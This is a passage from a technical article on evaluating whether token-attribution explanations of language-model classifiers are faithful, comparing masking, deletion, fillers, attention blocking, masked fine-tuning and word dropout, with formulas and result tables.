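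ROAR still has the fault that Hooker and colleagues conceded. Someone who has deployed a classifier wants to know whether explanations of that classifier are faithful, but ROAR only provides evidence about the models retrained to replace it.

Researchers still use ROAR (remove and retrain). *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for autoregressive models, says that ROAR-type checks left its ranking of methods unchanged but omits the figures. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores on images. It is unclear whether ROAR has a similar bias on text.

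### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues propose masked fine-tuning. They fine-tune the classifier once, on texts with any amount of masking, and then test and deploy that same classifier.

1. Leave half of each training batch unmasked.
2. For each example in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent, with every rate equally likely.
3. Mask each token with that probability and keep the label.
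4. Train on both halves together.
5. Make a masked copy of the validation data, and keep the version of the model that does best on the masked and unmasked copies combined.

Masked fine-tuning resembles Counterfactual Training but uses a wider range of masking rates. Hase and colleagues train on complete texts and on copies that lose at least half of their tokens, so their training doesn't include texts with only 10 per cent of tokens masked. Masked fine-tuning does include texts masked at that rate.

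Madsen and colleagues tried the method on two sizes of RoBERTa and 16 datasets, with five random seeds for each. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase, grammar, question answering and medical diagnosis. Performance on complete texts did not fall on average, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Performance did fall when they masked tokens in every training example.

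The average leaves out runs that failed to converge, so the claim of "no loss of performance" applies only to the successful runs. On two synthetic question-answering datasets, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, as many as three of the five runs of the larger model failed. Madsen and colleagues expect better training settings to fix this, but they didn't test any.

### Two checks on the masked inputs

Training a model on masks does not guarantee that it has learned to handle them. Madsen and colleagues use a simpler check, which is to mask every token. The model then has little information except the length of the text, so it should do at least as well as always choosing the most common label. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached that level, and ordinary ones did not.

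The check is easy to pass on some datasets. In SST-2, the most common label covers 51 per cent of the sentences, so a broken classifier that gives every blank text the same arbitrary label would either score 51 per cent and pass or score 49 per cent and barely fail. On 11 of the 16 datasets, the input also includes a second text that stays unmasked, which may let a model easily beat the most common label. The check also covers only full masking, while most of the test uses lower levels of masking.

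For those levels, Madsen and colleagues use MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test from computer vision that compares the model's internal vectors on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts.

1. Mask the validation texts at random rates, as in training, and run the model on them.
2. For each component of the vectors in each layer, record the largest value at any position in the text. The records show which values are normal.
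3. Mask a test text according to an explanation, run the model and take the same measurements.
4. Calculate how rare each value is. If $Z$ is a value from the validation texts and $z$ is the new one, the p-value is $\min(\Pr(Z \leq z),\ 1 - \Pr(Z \leq z))$.
5. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across layers, and finally across all the test texts.

The last step is necessary because a model has thousands of components, and some will look unusual by chance. Within a layer, and again across texts, MaSF uses Simes's method. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

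$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{i} \frac{n}{i}\, p_{(i)}$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. For p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the result is 0.03. Across layers it uses Fisher's method, which adds up $-2 \log p$ and so detects a text that is slightly unusual in many layers at once. After each of these two stages within a text, MaSF compares the result with the validation texts again to get a new p-value.

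Madsen and colleagues ran MaSF separately for each attribution method, because tokens chosen by an explanation differ from random ones. The masked inputs generally passed at the 5 per cent level after masked fine-tuning, but often failed after ordinary fine-tuning.

Passing shows only that the test found no difference. A few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed at full masking even after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to MaSF, because random masking rates produce very few fully masked validation texts, and note that the same models passed the simpler check. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that there are also few validation texts near full masking, so MaSF is least reliable at the masking levels furthest from ordinary text.

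### Faithfulness scores on 16 datasets

Once the inputs pass, the tester masks the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest importance scores, recalculates the scores on the masked text, masks another 10 per cent, and continues until every token is masked. Recalculating handles redundancy as recursive ROAR does, but without retraining. For example, leave-one-out may give "dull" and "tedious" low scores while both are present, then give one a higher score once the other is masked.

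The result is a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked, which Madsen and colleagues compare with the curve for random masking. Write $x_i$ for the share masked after step $i$, $p_i$ for performance when the explanation chooses the tokens, and $b_i$ for performance when chance does. The area between the curves is

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{x_{i+1} - x_i}{2} \left[ (b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1}) \right]$$

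The relative score divides $A$ by the area that an ideal explanation would achieve if it brought performance straight down to $b_I$, the level with everything masked:

$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{x_{i+1} - x_i}{2} \left[ (b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I) \right]}$$

These are the results for the smaller RoBERTa on SST-2, in per cent. A signed method separates tokens that support the label from tokens that oppose it, while an absolute method ranks them only by strength. Beam search searches directly for the masking order that scores best on the test.

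| Method | Area | Relative score | Relative score in recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 105.6 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 54.9 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Gradient (L2) | 12.2 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 23.5 | 18.6 |
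| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | −12.2 | – |

"L2" means that the method reduces each token's gradient to its length, which loses the sign.

A relative score can exceed 100 because the "ideal" explanation in the formula only removes evidence, which on SST-2 reduces the model's accuracy to about 51 per cent, close to chance. A signed method can lower accuracy further because it first masks the words that support the correct label and leaves the opposing words in place, so the model predicts the wrong label. The figures for signed leave-one-out imply an average accuracy of roughly 30 per cent over the whole test.

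Leave-one-out scores 171.3 with signs, but its absolute version scores 54.9, only 14.5 points above the gradient's 40.4. Most of the gap between signed leave-one-out and the gradient therefore comes from the use of signs.

The relative score is also unreliable for comparing results across datasets. Signed leave-one-out scores 323.1 on BoolQ, nearly twice its score on SST-2, but its area is 26.3, about half its area on SST-2. The BoolQ classifier is right about 80 per cent of the time on complete texts, and always choosing the most common label is right 62 per cent of the time, so the formula divides by a very small area.

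The plain gradient beat random masking on all 16 datasets, with relative scores from 36.8 to 97.3 on the smaller model. Signed input times gradient had a negative relative score on eight of the 16, which makes it a bad choice even though it is closely related to Integrated Gradients.

### Whether masked fine-tuning improves the explanations

Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes the explanations themselves more faithful, but their evidence for this is weaker. They acknowledge that they have no ablation comparing their models with the same models without masked fine-tuning. They argue that masks would be out-of-distribution for the models without it, so the scores would be invalid. They rely instead on a theoretical argument and two indirect comparisons.

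The paper makes a sensible theoretical argument that leave-one-out should improve when the model can handle masks, because leave-one-out works by masking. The paper also reports that leave-one-out and beam search consistently beat the gradient methods, but both use the same operation as the test, and beam search directly optimises the test score. The pattern is also inconsistent when signs are ignored. On a dataset of anaemia diagnoses, the gradient scored 62.1 and absolute leave-one-out scored 49.2, and on bAbI-2 the two tied at 96.3.

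The other comparison is with recursive ROAR, where the gradient scored 26.1 on SST-2 instead of 40.4. Madsen and colleagues call this comparison imperfect because the models differ and ROAR leaks labels, either of which could explain the gap.

A better experiment would plant a known cue in the training data, such as a nonsense word that always appears with one label, and check whether explanations identify it more often after masked fine-tuning. This would test the claim without using masks to judge the result. Until someone runs this experiment, the safer conclusion is that masked fine-tuning makes the measurement more trustworthy, which the two checks directly support.

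More recent work on BERT suggests that a model's familiarity with mask tokens does not guarantee that these tests will work as expected. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) studies a dementia classifier that reads its answer from a mask token inside a prompt. Removing the tokens that supposedly supported a dementia prediction had little effect, and inserting them did not restore the probability. Classifiers that read their answer from BERT's usual classification token responded as expected, even with the same prompt text. The cause may be either the mask-based prediction or the way attribution methods behave when the answer comes from the mask position. The paper does not test masked fine-tuning, but its results suggest caution when a classifier also uses a mask token for its output.

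The main practical limit of masked fine-tuning is that it has to happen before deployment, so it can't help a tester who receives a finished classifier. If the tester fine-tuned a second copy with masks and tested that, they would be measuring a different model, which is also the problem with ROAR. For a finished classifier, the tester can still use the mask token or attention blocking, keep masking levels low, and run MaSF to see where the inputs stop looking in-distribution.

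## Testing an autoregressive model by deleting tokens

Deleting tokens from an autoregressive model's input avoids using a mask token that the model was not trained on. However, the tester must make more decisions than with masking, and the shortened text can still be out of distribution.

### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to check an explanation of a model's answer about a film review. The prompt contains an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?"), the review, and a cue for the answer.

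The test follows the usual five steps, with deletion as the operator. The tester ranks and deletes only tokens from the review and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The random token sets for the win rate also come from the review.

Some papers use "deletion" for tests that replace tokens, so their results show the effect of the replacement or filler, not of removing the token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations put a baseline token in the gap to keep the length or tokenisation stable, and its own deletion score uses replacement. The deletion test in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, replaces question tokens with padding.

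### Which tokens to delete

A tokeniser may split "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Deleting only "flight" from "a flightless bird" then leaves "less" in front of "bird". It is usually better to add up the scores of a word's pieces and delete the whole word.

The random sets should then have the same number of tokens and words as the explanation's set, because deleting long words removes more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar bias in a test that keeps each word with a probability set by its score. When a method gives higher scores on average, the test keeps more of the text, and this alone can make the method look more faithful.

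The tester should leave the instruction intact, including its label words. If the tester deletes "negative" from the question, the probability of that answer may fall simply because it is no longer listed as an option. The tester can delete the same word from the review, where it is part of the evidence.

Chat models also need their template, the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) perturbs only the passage that contains the evidence and leaves special tokens and instructions unchanged. *Tracing the Evidence* also leaves the template unchanged, but one of its two settings alters the user's question along with the image. This makes sense if the goal is to test how much the model relied on the question.

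The last token of the prompt has to stay because the model predicts the next token from that token's vector. The first token also needs care. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) examines why GPT-2 gives so much attention to the first position and finds that the keys there match a fixed component of the model's queries unusually well. If the tester deletes the first word, the next word moves into that position and receives that attention instead. Putting the instruction before the review avoids this.

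### Position numbers and re-tokenising

After a deletion, the tester can renumber the remaining tokens without gaps or let each keep its original position number. Software renumbers by default.

Keeping the original position numbers preserves the distances between tokens but leaves gaps that do not occur in ordinary training text. It is equivalent to blocking attention to the deleted token in every layer, because one token's vector can affect another's only through attention.

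The numbering matters most for models with a learned vector for each position. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, gave such models complete sentences but started the numbering at, for example, 101 instead of 1. The distances between words were unchanged, yet GPT-2 and OPT became worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 gave more than 70 per cent of the sentences their highest probability under the normal numbering.

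Shifting every position by the same amount does not affect models that use only relative distances, such as Llama and Gemma. Leaving a gap where a token was deleted does affect them, because the token after the gap has no neighbour one step back. Renumbering the remaining tokens is therefore the safer default for a model that has had no special training.

The tester must also decide whether to delete tokens directly or to delete words from the text and run the tokeniser again. GPT-2's tokeniser treats a space as part of the word that follows, so it encodes a word differently at the start of a sentence, according to the documentation of MindFormers, a software library. Deleting the first token of "The film failed" leaves the version of "film" with a space in front, whereas running the tokeniser on "film failed" would produce the version without one.

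The effect can be larger when deletions cut through words. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes the same problem in models of DNA, where a test replaces one letter at a time. One of the models uses a tokeniser that merges common runs of letters into longer tokens, so each replacement can change how the tokeniser divides the sequence. That model's score combines the effects of replacing a letter and dividing the sequence differently.

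*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* gives changed positions and re-tokenising as its reasons for blocking attention instead of deleting tokens. Deleting whole words together with their leading spaces can avoid most of the tokenisation problem. Running the tokeniser on the shortened text and comparing its tokens with the original ones will catch the remaining cases.

### Scoring a label or a fixed response

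For a classification prompt, the simplest score is the probability of the label word the model chose on the full input. This can fall for reasons unrelated to the review. For example, deletion might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.60 to 0.30 and that of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.10 because the model is now more likely to begin its answer with another word. The raw score falls by 0.30, but the share of "negative" in the two labels' combined probability stays at 0.75. Reporting both the share and the raw probability shows whether deletion changed the labels' relative probabilities or only the model's tendency to answer with a label.

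Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh apply the same idea to the explanations. They score each token by its effect on the difference between the predicted label and the next most likely label. The attribution method should explain the same difference that the test measures.

When the output is a longer text, the tester can keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains after the deletion:

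$$\log \Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \Pr(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $T$ is its length in tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* keeps the response fixed because the aim is to explain that response. Generating a new one would mix real changes with changes in wording.

A fixed response can also hide a real effect of deleting tokens. If the response begins "This review is negative because", the model can predict much of what follows from those words, even when the review's most important words are missing. Scoring only the word "negative" would detect the effect better.

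Huang and Chan compare the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{i} \left( \sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i} \right)^2}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities they give to token $i$. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. If the probabilities of the only two possible answers change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.50, the distance is about 0.32. It can be computed without a label, but it reflects every change in the output, including those caused by odd text.

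### Fillers and deletion on GPT-2

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether filler tokens could substitute for deletion on GPT-2. They took 100 sentences from SST-2 and kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest. They either deleted the rest or replaced them with the unknown-word token or padding. The table shows how often the explanation's tokens preserved the prediction better than random tokens did.

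| Operator | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking produces degenerate outputs in autoregressive models, and they do not use it in their main experiments on these models.

The difference between operators is large, but the deletion results are weak evidence that either method is faithful. With 100 sentences, the standard error of a win rate is at most 5 percentage points. Attention's win rate of 59.8 per cent may therefore be only about two standard errors above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and the gradient's 52.8 per cent is indistinguishable from chance.

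GPT-2 also performs poorly on the task. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tried five wordings of the prompt on SST-2. GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 52 to 74 per cent, and attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent. The highest win rate came from the prompt with 52 per cent accuracy, which is about what a constant answer would achieve, so the predictions being explained were close to guesses.

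The two fillers may even have been the same token. Hugging Face's default GPT-2 configuration defines no padding token, so a tester has to choose one. The MindFormers version of the tokeniser uses the end-of-text token for both padding and unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty do not name the tokens they used, but a shared token would explain why the two sets of results are so close. The end-of-text token would also have been a poor blank, because it separates unrelated documents in GPT-2's training text. A sentence full of these tokens would look like many tiny documents, which could lead the model to ignore the words before each boundary.

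### Why a win rate can fall far below 50 per cent

A win rate of 13 per cent seems to mean that attention picks tokens much worse than random ones. That is possible, but ties could produce the same number. Basu and Chakraborty calculate the win rate as

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{NSR}_{\text{obs}} > \text{NSR}_i\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of random sets, and the bracket counts 1 if the explanation's set did strictly better than random set $i$ and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as a loss. NSR, or normalised score retention, is the share of the original score that survives:

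$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score on the full input, $s(x_r)$ is the score with only the tokens in $r$ kept, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score on an empty input.

If fillers make GPT-2 give nearly the same output whichever tokens remain, most comparisons could end in a tie. If a share $\tau$ of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, the win rate would be $(1 - \tau)/2$. Ties in 74 per cent of comparisons would give a win rate of 13 per cent, and ties in 56 per cent would give the gradient's 22 per cent.

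This is an inference, since Basu and Chakraborty do not report how many comparisons were ties. Exact ties are rare between unrounded probabilities, but the code may create them by replacing negative NSR values with 0. They state that NSR lies between 0 and 1, although the formula can give values outside that range. Suppose the code does replace negative values, and an empty input scores 0.50. If every filler-heavy sentence scores between 0.45 and 0.49, every NSR becomes exactly 0. The explanation being tested would then have a win rate of 0 even if its own sentence had the highest score.

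Two checks would show whether the cause is ties or a wrong ranking. The first is to count each tie as half a win, which would bring the rate back to about 50 per cent if ties were the cause. The second is to keep the lowest-ranked tokens instead of the highest-ranked ones. These should easily beat random sets if attention ranked tokens in the wrong order, but they would also lose if the outputs were constant.

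The ablation shows that replacing tokens with fillers and deleting them give very different results on GPT-2. It can't show which operator is more valid, because a higher win rate doesn't establish validity. That requires evidence about the altered inputs.

### How unusual the altered sentences are

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unlikely altered sentences are under the model that processes them. They calculated the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, of 200 original sentences from SST-2. They set a threshold at the 99th percentile, which about 1 per cent of the original sentences exceed. They then removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the tokens, using the rankings from each of six attribution methods, and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold.

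The table gives the percentages for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b. KernelSHAP is a method similar to LIME.

| Attribution method | Deletion | Mask token | Unknown-word token | Attention blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L1) | 19.9 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 80.9 |
| Gradient (L2) | 21.9 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 80.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 32.8 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 77.4 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 65.8 |
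| KernelSHAP | 81.4 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 74.1 |
| Input times gradient | 83.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 70.6 |

Deletion produced fewer unusual sentences than either filler for every attribution method, but even its lowest rate was about 20 times the rate for original sentences. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own editor, which fills the gaps with fluent text, kept the rate below 11 per cent.

In the deletion column, the rate for input times gradient was four times the rate for the gradient, even though each method deleted the same share of tokens. This difference supports the earlier point that random baselines can't cancel the whole disturbance.

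The size of deletion's advantage is doubtful, partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do not state whether they divide the negative log-likelihood by the number of tokens. If they use the total, deletion lowers it simply by leaving fewer tokens to add up. For example, a 20-token sentence that averages 4 units per token has a total of 80. After six deletions, the average for the remaining 14 tokens would have to rise to about 5.7 before the total returned to 80. Masking does not lower the total this way because it keeps the sentence the same length.

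The likelihood presumably also includes the probabilities of the mask tokens. Since the model has learned almost never to produce these tokens, each one greatly lowers the likelihood, even if it barely affects how the model processes the other words. The figures for attention blocking have a related problem, because the blocked words are still in the text and may count towards its likelihood.

A fairer comparison would average the negative log-likelihood over only the original words that remain, which are the same under every operator. Deletion might well keep its advantage, but we can't tell from the present figures how large that advantage is.

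### The fine-tuned Gemma

The results were very different for a Gemma-2b that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had fine-tuned on the classification task. With the three attribution methods they highlight, no operator put more than 2.3 per cent of the SST-2 sentences over the threshold. Across all six methods, the highest rates were 3.4 per cent on SST-2 and 8.8 per cent on AG News, a set of news articles with four topic labels.

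Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh describe the fine-tuned model as more resilient to altered input. They also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning made models less sensitive to changes in style. These are different explanations, because a resilient model still classifies well when words are missing, while an insensitive one may classify badly without its likelihoods reflecting that the input is unusual.

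Insensitivity seems to be at least part of the answer. On SST-2, at most 0.5 per cent of sentences with mask tokens exceeded the threshold, a smaller share than for the original sentences. If the model still estimated text likelihoods accurately, it would not rate damaged sentences as more ordinary than intact ones. Fine-tuning on labels does little to keep those likelihoods accurate, and they also determine the threshold.

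The fine-tuned model may still be robust to odd inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found that, on the fine-tuned model, the operators gave much more consistent results about which attribution methods were faithful, which would make sense if odd inputs disturbed that model less. A tester could check this directly by deleting random words and measuring how often the classifier is still right, as Hase and colleagues did with BERT. The tester could also score the sentences with the original Gemma to find out how odd they are as text.

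On this measure, the fine-tuned model's results give no reason to prefer deletion. Its rates were slightly higher with deletion than with the mask token in all 12 combinations of attribution method and dataset (SST-2 and AG News). But the differences are small and the detector may be unreliable, so the results are at most weak evidence for masking.

### GPT-2 on incomplete contexts

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, examined what goes wrong when a model predicts the next token from only some of the earlier ones. Suppose it has to predict the third token and knows only the first. A correct prediction would consider every possible second token and weight each by its probability:

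$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_{k} f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1)$$

Here $f$ is the model's ordinary prediction from a complete context, and $k$ runs over the vocabulary. This calculation would take far too long for many missing tokens, so testers give the model the shortened context and use its prediction instead. Ordinary training does not ensure that the two results agree.

Vafa and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial language in which the right answer is known. Each sequence has 17 random 0s and 1s, an equals sign, and a final digit that shows which was more common. If a model is given only one of the 17 digits, and that digit is a 1, it should assign a probability of about 0.60 to the final digit being 1. Models with ordinary training were too confident when most digits were missing, although they predicted complete sequences as well as models trained on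 incomplete sequences.

GPT-2 failed more obviously. When its context contained only the word "the", in any position except the first, it predicted "the" again as the most likely next word.

In that experiment, the word "the" kept its original position number, so nothing occupied the first position. GPT-2 depends on that position and handles shifted numbering badly even when no words are missing, so the numbering may have caused part of the failure. Renumbering would put "the" first, where GPT-2 makes sensible predictions.

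Renumbering doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the model would then predict what follows "the" at the start of a text instead of what follows several unknown words and "the".

### Training with word dropout

Vafa and colleagues address this by training the model on incomplete contexts, a technique called word dropout. The model learns to predict each token from a random subset $S$ of the tokens before it:

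$$\max_{f} \ \mathbb{E}_{y}\, \mathbb{E}_{S} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f(y_t \mid y_{S_{<t}}) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts and subsets, and $S_{<t}$ contains the positions in $S$ before $t$. As in Counterfactual Training, the model learns to match the true frequencies for each fragment, which are the frequencies that summing over the missing tokens would give.

If training sampled every subset of GPT-2's 1,024-token context with equal probability, 99 per cent of the samples would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would almost never train on a short fragment. Vafa and colleagues therefore use complete contexts half of the time. For the other half, they pick a size uniformly at random, from one token to the full length, and then a random subset of that size.

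Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with word dropout for a further 62,500 steps on public web text, which took 15 hours on one graphics processor. Perplexity on complete texts, a measure of prediction error, improved from 18.3 to 17.1. They attribute the improvement to the test text being more similar to the new training text than to GPT-2's original data. The result therefore suggests that the training did no harm, but it doesn't show that word dropout improves a language model.

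After the training, GPT-2 no longer repeated "the", and the explanations became shorter. One of the prompts Vafa and colleagues built mentions a flight to Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence, and ends just before the name of the capital. For each attribution method, they added a prompt's words in order of importance until the model predicted the same next word as it did from the full prompt. Their own greedy method adds whichever word most raises the probability of that prediction.

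| Method | Tokens needed, ordinary GPT-2 | Tokens needed, after word dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Attention, all layers | 19.5 | 14.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 20.1 | 16.7 |
| Gradient (L2) | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 34.9 | 28.1 |

The greedy method's selections also avoided the irrelevant sentence more often after the training, in 43 per cent of cases, up from 30 per cent. Vafa and colleagues describe the improvement as "across the board", which is slightly too strong because the gradient's selections avoided that sentence in 6 per cent of cases, down from 8 per cent, a difference of three or four prompts out of 175.

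The shorter selections suggest that ordinary GPT-2 needed many of its extra tokens just to make the context look normal. Part of the change could also come from the fine-tuned model relying on different words. As with masked fine-tuning, the training has to happen before deployment.

Vafa and colleagues drop a word by blocking attention to it in every layer, so the remaining words keep their original position numbers. A test of their model should do the same, because renumbering the words would create inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

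### How far autoregressive models need deletion

For an off-the-shelf autoregressive model, deleting tokens is better than replacing them with a filler the model wasn't trained on. The likelihoods for the instruction-tuned Gemma support this, despite doubts about how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated them. The GPT-2 ablation is weaker evidence, because ties may explain its low win rates and the model could barely do the task.

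Autoregressive models don't always need to be tested by deletion. The choice depends on whether training prepared the model for the altered input, and a model that predicts from left to right can still be trained on such inputs. Word dropout prepares a model for inputs in which tokens are missing but their position numbers are kept. A model that has learned to process mask tokens can be tested by masking. For a classifier fine-tuned only on complete texts, the evidence doesn't clearly favour deletion or masking, so the tester should measure the classifier's accuracy under random deletion and random masking before choosing one.

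## Other ways to remove a token's information

If a model has no trained mask token and the tester doesn't want to shorten the text, the tester can replace the token with a blank or with other words, stop the model from attending to it, or erase part of its embedding. The tester can also adapt the model or correct its output so that missing text disturbs the result less.

### Padding, end-of-text and zero embeddings

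Tests of large models still use fillers, because a filler keeps every other token in its position and requires no training. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replace whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, in descending order of score. After each replacement, they measure the probability that Llama 3 or Qwen 3 assigns to its original answer.

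Four of their five basic attribution methods also use the end-of-sequence token as a blank, so the test might favour them, but there is little sign of this in the results. The fifth, ReAGent, fills gaps with a second language model's predictions. On a set of multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, ReAGent scored 0.358 (lower is better). The two methods that replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens scored 0.332 and 0.341, and Integrated Gradients, which also uses that token, scored 0.474.

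In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) instead replace the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros, then measure how much the log-probability of the correct next token falls. They test six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

A zero embedding sounds like pure absence, but the model still processes it as a token. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

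$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l \leq i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the queries and keys and $m$ is their length. In the first layer of a Llama model, a zero embedding produces a zero key, so the top of the fraction is $\exp(0) = 1$ and the blank still receives some attention. The blank's query is zero too, so it attends equally to every position it can see and picks up an average of their contents. From the second layer on, it is no longer blank.

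Other fillers can attract far too much attention by acting as attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of the attention almost regardless of what they contain. If a word receives 5 per cent of the attention from a later position and its replacement receives 40 per cent, the combined share of the other words falls from 95 to 60 per cent. The output may then change greatly even if the word was irrelevant.

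For this reason, Liu and colleagues avoid beginning- and end-of-text tokens when they repeat their test with padding. Qwen2.5 is an exception, because it uses the same token for padding and end of text. They also attribute distortions in Integrated Gradients to attention sinks when the whole input is close to zero, which suggests that zeroing most of a text could cause the same problem.

Replacing randomly chosen tokens with a filler gives a measure of how much the filler itself disturbs the model. On a translation task with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, zeroing random tokens lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.41, while replacing them with padding lowered it by 0.85. With the 4-billion-parameter version, zeroing lowered it by 0.18 and padding by 0.14. Neither filler is milder in general, so the tester has to measure the disturbance on the model being tested.

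### Telling the model that words are missing

With an instruction-tuned model, researchers can explain in the prompt what a blank means. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?*, replace words with "[REDACTED]", tell the model that the text may contain redacted words, and allow it to answer "unknown". To test the model's own explanations, they ask it which words were important, redact those words, and ask for the label again in a new conversation. If the explanation was faithful, the model should no longer be able to make the same prediction.

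Replacing words with "[REDACTED]" only requires sending text to the model, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It also marks where the missing words were. However, the input length may change because a tokeniser can split "[REDACTED]" into several tokens.

The marker also has a meaning. In ordinary text, redaction suggests secrecy, legal trouble or bad language, so "the acting was [REDACTED]" may sound like an insult. The tester can measure this effect by inserting the marker into a review without removing anything. If the probability of "negative" rises, the model is treating the marker as evidence of a negative review.

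Allowing "unknown" as an answer gives the model a sensible response to a nearly empty text, but the probability of "negative" can then fall because probability has moved to either "positive" or "unknown". The tester should report all three probabilities to distinguish these results.

### Attention blocking

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks attention to tokens instead of deleting them, to avoid moving later tokens and re-tokenising the text. It uses this method to test MACS, an attribution method that looks for tokens that the output attends to strongly in every layer.

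The test ran on Llama 3.1 8B with 350 questions about short passages, and blocked up to 20 per cent of each passage. It blocked the most influential tokens first, then repeated the process with the least influential first. The score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) compares two runs that block the same number of tokens, so any disturbance that depends only on that number cancels out, as it does with a random baseline.

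The table gives the results for the word overlap between the new answer and the original one, relative to the overlap with nothing blocked.

| Method | Least influential first | Most influential first | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.932 | 0.609 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.933 | 0.619 | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.906 | 0.823 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.838 | 0.783 | 0.055 |

The results don't show that a test that blocks attention favours methods based on attention. AttnLRP, which works backwards from the output, did as well as MACS, while Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, did badly.

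Blocking removes the token's information completely only if it starts early enough. Each layer mixes information between positions, so after a few layers the vector for "film" in "not a good film" contains information about "good". If the block starts only when the model generates the answer, that information can still affect the answer through "film". Applying the block in every layer while the model reads the prompt prevents information about "good" from reaching "film".

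According to the MACS paper, no position can attend to a blocked token. This prevents the leak if the rule also applies while the model reads the prompt. The paper does not test for leaks, but a simple test would be to replace the blocked token with a completely different one, such as "good" with "purple", and run the model again. If the block is complete, the output will be the same apart from rounding.

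Attention blocking requires control over the model's attention mask, which usually means access to the weights. It also leaves the unusual position gaps described earlier. Blocking the first token is especially risky because that token is often an attention sink.

### The counterfactual editor

Natural replacement avoids blanks by filling the gap with real words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model, the editor, which they trained to fill in masked text so that it fits a given label. The classifier never sees a mask. Their test works as follows:

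1. Find the classifier's second most likely label for the text.
2. Mask the 10 per cent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the second label, and have it write a complete version.
4. Run the classifier on the new version.
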